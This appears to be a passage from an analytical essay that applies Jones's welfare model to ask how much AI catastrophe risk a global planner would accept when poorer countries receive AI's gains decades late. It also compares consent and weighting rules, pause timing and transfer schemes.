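The global cutoff is an average of the national cutoffs, weighted by each country's population times its welfare per person with AI. A planner who uses these weights will never accept more risk than the most willing country or less than the least willing one.

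### A world where most people wait

Suppose that 20% of people live in frontier economies, where AI's gains start at once, and 80% live in countries that get the same gains 20 years later. Suppose also that the curvature of utility is 2 and that each person values a year of life at 6 years of their own consumption. Each person then has 325 units of welfare without AI. AI adds 16.7 units per person in the frontier economies and 7.5 units elsewhere. For every 100 people, the total gain is about 932 units and total welfare with AI is about 33,432. The highest catastrophe risk the planner would accept is the gain divided by total welfare with AI, or 2.8%.

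| Assumptions | No delay | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years | Gains never arrive | Developer country's own cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 2, income gains only | 4.9% | 3.6% | 2.8% | 1.8% | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| γ = 2, death rate also halved | 29% | 26% | 23% | 18% | 7.6% | 29% |
| Logarithmic utility, same value of a year of life everywhere | 36% | 33% | 30% | 24% | 10% | 36% |
| One logarithmic function, delayed countries at a tenth of frontier consumption | 44% | 40% | 36% | 30% | 13% | 36% |

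*The global planner's risk cutoff by length of delay, with 20% of people in frontier economies. Calculated from Jones's formula with 10% growth under AI, 2% growth without it and an effective discount rate of 2%. The first three rows use a value of a year of life of 6 for everyone.*

The developer country would accept a catastrophe risk of up to 4.9% however long others wait, so delay creates a range of risks at which it would deploy AI and the planner would not. One example is a 3% risk with a 20-year delay. Deployment then gives the 20 people in the frontier economies a total expected gain of about 128 units, while the 80 people elsewhere have a total expected loss of about 199.

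But the planner's decision at 3% is close, and it would reverse if the delay were less than about 17 years or if more people lived in frontier economies. If China counts as a frontier economy, as in Coefficient Giving's model, roughly two thirds of the world's people live in delayed countries instead of four fifths, and the planner's cutoff at a 20-year delay is 3.1%.

If AI only raises incomes, delay can change the planner's decision only when the risk is between 1.0% and 4.9%. Many published estimates are higher. Growiec and Prettner note that several heads of AI companies have put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 10 to 25%. In February 2025, the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was a 9% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, and about 8 percentage points of that came from AI. Anyone who accepts these estimates and a curvature of 2 should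 refuse the gamble whether or not poor countries have to wait, unless AI also brings large medical gains.

If AI halves the death rate as well, the planner would accept a catastrophe risk of up to 23% if the gains reach poorer countries after 20 years, 18% if they take 40 years, and only 7.6% if neither kind of gain ever leaves the frontier economies. The acceptable risk therefore depends more on whether treatments eventually reach most people than on whether they take 20 or 40 years to do so.

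Some people choose an acceptable risk without a welfare formula. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction from AI development that a person would accept. Aaronson's own is 2%. The planner in the first row of the table would accept a higher risk than that for any delay shorter than about 35 years.

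Häggström, a mathematician, warns against applying such a number to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. The planner's cutoff is also a limit on the total risk from all the systems needed to produce the gains. If the boom required ten equally dangerous releases, a 2.8% cutoff would allow each one less than a 0.3% risk.

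Developers may accept more risk than even their own country's cutoff. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie 2026), a student's draft, adds a race between two teams to Jones's simpler model with logarithmic utility, in which a planner would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. Suppose losing would cost a team 30% of its consumption, and the leading team has half the head start it would need to feel secure. The leader then keeps using AI until the chance of extinction is about 75%, because a smaller risk would tempt its rival to overtake it. The parameters are guesses, but the example shows why a developer country might accept a risk above 4.9%. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder 2021) finds that humanity can rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish actors would rationally accept larger risks.

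### When the people who wait are poor

The last row of the table uses one logarithmic utility function for the whole world, instead of assuming that everyone values a year of life at the same multiple of consumption. Consumption in the delayed countries is set at a tenth of the frontier level. People start with 235 units of welfare in the delayed countries and 350 in the frontier economies, and an immediate boom would add 200 in both. With no delay, the delayed countries would accept a risk of 46% and the developer country 36%, so the planner's average is 44%.

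Delay lowers the planner's cutoff here too, but the planner becomes stricter than the developer country only when the delay exceeds about 20 years, which is also the break-even delay for a single poor country. The two delays match because the planner's cutoff is an average of the two national cutoffs, so it equals the developer country's only when the delayed country's does, whatever the population shares.

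The third row separates the effect of logarithmic utility from that of a lower value of life by keeping logarithmic utility but setting the value of a year of life at 6 everywhere. The planner then accepts less catastrophe risk than the developer country does at any delay.

Using one logarithmic function for everyone raises an ethical problem. A year of life adds 3.7 units to the world total in a delayed country and 6 in a frontier economy, so the planner treats a poor person's death as a smaller loss. But correcting this changes the cutoffs little. If the planner scales up everyone's welfare in the delayed countries until a year of life counts equally everywhere, the cutoffs are 44%, 36% and 29% at delays of 0, 20 and 40 years. Each country still trades consumption against risk at its own rate, and that rate affects the cutoffs far more than the value the planner places on a life.

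### Other ways of counting people

The planner so far has given every person's welfare equal weight. Other rules lead to different cutoffs.

| Rule | γ = 2, no delay | γ = 2, 20 years | γ = 2, 40 years | One logarithmic function, no delay | One logarithmic function, 20 years | One logarithmic function, 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per person | 4.9% | 2.8% | 1.8% | 44% | 36% | 30% |
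| Weight by income | 4.9% | 4.1% | 3.8% | 39% | 36% | 35% |
| Double weight in delayed countries | 4.9% | 2.6% | 1.5% | 45% | 36% | 29% |
| Majority of the world's people | 4.9% | 2.3% | 1.0% | 46% | 36% | 28% |
| Veto for every country | 4.9% | 2.3% | 1.0% | 36% | 36% | 28% |

*Global risk cutoffs for income gains alone, calculated with the same assumptions as the previous table. The income weights assume that delayed countries have a tenth of frontier consumption.*

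Every rule gives about 36% in the column for one logarithmic function and a 20-year delay, because 20 years is close to the break-even delay. At the break-even delay, all countries have the same cutoff, so it doesn't matter how the planner weighs them.

Weighting by income adds up gains and losses in dollars, as a simple cost-benefit analysis does. It assumes that an extra dollar does as much good for a rich person as for a poor one. The delayed countries have 80% of the people but only 29% of the weight, and with one logarithmic function a year of life there counts about one-sixteenth as much as a year in a frontier economy. The planner's decisions are therefore close to the developer country's. As the delay rises from 0 to 40 years, the cutoff falls only from 39% to 35%. When an analysis finds that delay hardly matters, this kind of weighting may be the reason.

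Bostrom distinguishes two reasons for giving $100 to a poor person instead of a rich one. The first is that the poor person may benefit more from the money, which the utility function already captures. The second is that they may have a stronger claim to any benefit because their life has gone worse overall. Extra weight for the worst off rests on this second reason, which would justify it even if the benefits were equal.

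Bostrom argues that this second reason favours launching superintelligence earlier, since people who are poor, old or sick have less to lose and more to gain. He also considers whether the argument is weaker for poor countries because people there are younger on average and could wait longer. They still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, though the gap is much narrower than the gap in life expectancy at birth, which can be more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries.

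This argument holds only if the gains reach the worst off promptly. With one logarithmic function in the table, doubling the weight of people in delayed countries raises the cutoff slightly when there is no delay but lowers it when the delay is 40 years. With a curvature of 2, extra weight lowers the cutoff at any delay. Many old and sick people in a delayed country would not live to see the gains. Bostrom acknowledges that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but leaves that question outside the scope of his paper.

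### Consent

If every country had a veto, the global cutoff would be the lowest of nearly 200 national cutoffs. It would be set by the country with the longest delay or the most doubtful gains, and a country that expected nothing from AI would make it zero. The rule treats imposing a risk on people as a wrong that benefits to others cannot justify.

Häggström compares AI companies with a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising bridge to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car, though the driver at least asks the passengers. Häggström does not think medical informed consent can simply be extended to the whole world. If each person had a veto, no project that affected many people could go ahead, and under any weaker rule, some people would face risks they had not agreed to. He favours collective consent through democratic elections in which voters understand what is at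 stake.

In *Full speed ahead!*, his reply to Bostrom, Häggström asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. If people voted only in their own interests, the delayed countries, where 80% of people live, would decide the result. With a curvature of 2 and a 20-year delay, the majority would accept a risk of up to 2.3%. The planner would accept up to 2.8%, because large gains to a minority can outweigh small losses to a majority. With one logarithmic function and no delay, however, the majority would accept 46%, more than the developer country itself would want.

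Real voters would probably not follow the formula. Häggström doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of being killed in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000.

### Whether delay is a reason to start sooner

To decide whether to delay deployment, the planner has to compare the value of a year's gains with the reduction in risk that a year of safety work could achieve. If poor countries will have to wait 20 years after deployment for the gains, a one-year delay moves those gains from year 20 to year 21, and people die in the meantime.

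With a curvature of 2, postponing the gains by one year reduces their value by about 3.9%. If no country faced a delay in receiving AI's benefits, a one-year pause would reduce the world's welfare per person by 0.65 units out of 341.7. The pause would therefore be worthwhile if it lowered the catastrophe risk by more than about 0.19 percentage points.

With a 20-year delay for 80% of people, the required reduction is smaller, about 0.11 points. For a delayed country deciding alone, it is about 0.09 points. The delay reduces the value lost to a pause because the planner has already discounted most of the gains that the pause would postpone. By the same arithmetic, the required reduction is about 4% of the cutoff.

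These thresholds leave out the extra year of life that a one-year pause gives everyone before they face the danger of deployment. If the risk is 3%, counting that year lowers the required reduction in risk from 0.19 to 0.14 percentage points with no delay, and from 0.11 to 0.05 points for the planner with a 20-year delay. In the 20-year case, the pause would be worthwhile if safety researchers removed about a fiftieth of the risk during that year.

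Medical gains make a pause much harder to justify. If AI would also halve the death rate, and again leaving out the year lived safely, a one-year pause must reduce the risk by about 0.64 percentage points with no delay in benefits to poorer countries, and by 0.49 points with a 20-year delay. If the risk is 3%, a half-point reduction means removing a sixth of it in a single year.

Houlden has since corrected his calculations of the best length of pause. His original code selected the best pause among nearby alternatives instead of searching all of them. The corrected version finds that some pause is best in cases where the original did not.

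### Bostrom's case for people now alive

Bostrom's paper contains the most detailed argument for moving quickly. The simple version discussed earlier compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. In a fuller version, he lets safety research reduce the danger while people wait. Let *m₀* be the yearly death rate before the launch, *m₁* the rate after a successful launch, *p* the risk of killing everyone if the launch were today, and *s* the yearly rate at which that risk falls. Life expectancy is highest if the launch comes after:

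best wait = (1/s) × ln[p(m₀ + s) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch immediately. With the life expectancies from his simple version, *m₀* is 1/40 and *m₁* is 1/1,400. If safety work reduces the risk by 10% a year, launching immediately is best at any starting risk below about 19%. At a starting risk of 20%, the best wait is 8 months.

Adding a 20-year delay to this model hardly changes the answer. For people in a late country, an immediate launch is best at any risk below about 18%, and at a starting risk of 20% the best wait is 10 months. The delay makes a successful launch less valuable to them, but it reduces what they lose from a failed launch and from waiting by almost the same proportion.

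The result depends on the prospect of extremely long lives. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, an immediate launch would be best when the catastrophe risk was below 6.4% with no delay in benefits to poorer countries, or below 4.5% with a 20-year delay. At a starting risk of 20%, the best wait before launch would be 11 years with no delay and 14 years with the 20-year delay. A country that received the benefits late would then disagree with the developer country over timing and prefer a later launch.

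In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to develop a sufficiently capable system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after such a system exists, when researchers can test it and use it to help with their work, and to slow later because they have solved the easiest problems. A planner who cares about countries that receive AI's benefits late could accept this plan and pause for somewhat longer.

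He also lists ways a badly designed pause could backfire. Development might move to less cooperative countries or secret military programmes, and a temporary ban might become permanent. The pause calculations above include none of these dangers.

### If decades hardly count

In the version of his paper posted on an online forum, Bostrom says he planned a second analysis aimed at reducing extinction risk for the sake of all future generations, but set it aside. His 2003 work showed that, from this wider perspective, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

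In *Staking Our Future*, the philosopher Mogensen describes a *longtermist* position, which holds that outcomes in the far future largely determine which option is best. On this view, we can often ignore the next few centuries when we compare options. A delay of 20 or 40 years would then be too short to matter, and the disagreement between the planner and the developer country wouldn't matter either.

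Jones shows that, on this view, the acceptable risk for income gains approaches zero as the effective discount rate does, even if AI brings infinite consumption. At a rate of 0.1% a year and a curvature of 2, the planner's risk cutoff is about 0.54% with no delay and 0.39% with a 20-year delay. The delay now changes the cutoff by only 0.15 percentage points, but a developer who wants to take a 3% risk would exceed the cutoff either way. The proportional effect of delay remains even with no discounting. A 20-year delay for 80% of people would then remove about a quarter of the income gain, because ordinary growth would have made them richer anyway.

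Counting future people makes the potential loss far larger. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone alive means 8,000 expected deaths. In one estimate by Bostrom, which Häggström calls conservative, 10,000 trillion people could live on Earth in future. Counting them as well raises the expected loss to 10 billion lives. Decision theorists disagree about whether to trust calculations that multiply tiny probabilities by huge numbers. Häggström now sees arguments about future generations as an impractical detour, since the danger to people alive today is reason enough to act.

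On the long-run view, medical gains can support a high cutoff that depends on whether poor countries ever get the gains, not on how long they wait. In Jones's example of doubled lifespans with no discounting, the cutoff would still be 50% if most countries got the longer lives 40 years late, because a few decades are negligible in an endless future. It would fall to about 17% if 80% of people never got the longer lives.

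AI could also protect humanity from other threats, which is Aaronson's reason for accepting a 2% risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that something other than AI will eventually end human life, and that AI would halve that chance. Humanity's chance of surviving these threats would rise from 90% to 95%, so a planner who cared only about survival would accept a risk from AI of up to 1 − 0.90/0.95, or 5.3%. Protection against a worldwide catastrophe is the only large benefit of AI that would reach poor countries as soon as it reached rich ones. But the 10% and the halving are both invented, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate the real numbers.

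### Shortening the delay

So far, the planner has taken the delay as given. Coefficient Giving says that economic policy can change it, and suggests that helping poor countries keep pace may be the second most important task for human welfare, after preventing catastrophes caused by AI. It has promised a later essay with ideas for specific policies.

With a curvature of 2 and a delay of about 20 years, shortening the delay by one year is worth as much to the planner as lowering the catastrophe risk by about 0.07 percentage points. Cutting the delay from 20 years to 10 would raise the highest risk the planner would accept from 2.8% to 3.6%, enough to make a 3% risk acceptable. The value people place on income gains limits how much a shorter delay can raise this cutoff. Even with no delay, the planner would refuse any risk above 4.9%.

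Sharing the gains could achieve the same result without faster adoption. At a 3% risk and a 20-year delay, people in the delayed countries would be no worse off in expectation if their consumption were 23% higher during the wait. If they each consume a tenth as much as people in the frontier economies and outnumber them four to one, this transfer would initially cost the frontier economies about 9% of their consumption. That share would fall to less than 2% by year 20 as the frontier economies boomed. People in the frontier economies would give up only about 3% of their welfare gain, and both groups would then be willing to accept the risk.

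A transfer of that size far exceeds what rich countries now give in foreign aid. It would also have to continue for two decades after deployment, when the frontier economies would no longer need anyone's consent. A planner therefore could not safely raise the cutoff based only on a promise to pay. The delayed countries would need some way to enforce that promise, such as money paid in advance or a lasting claim on the income from AI.
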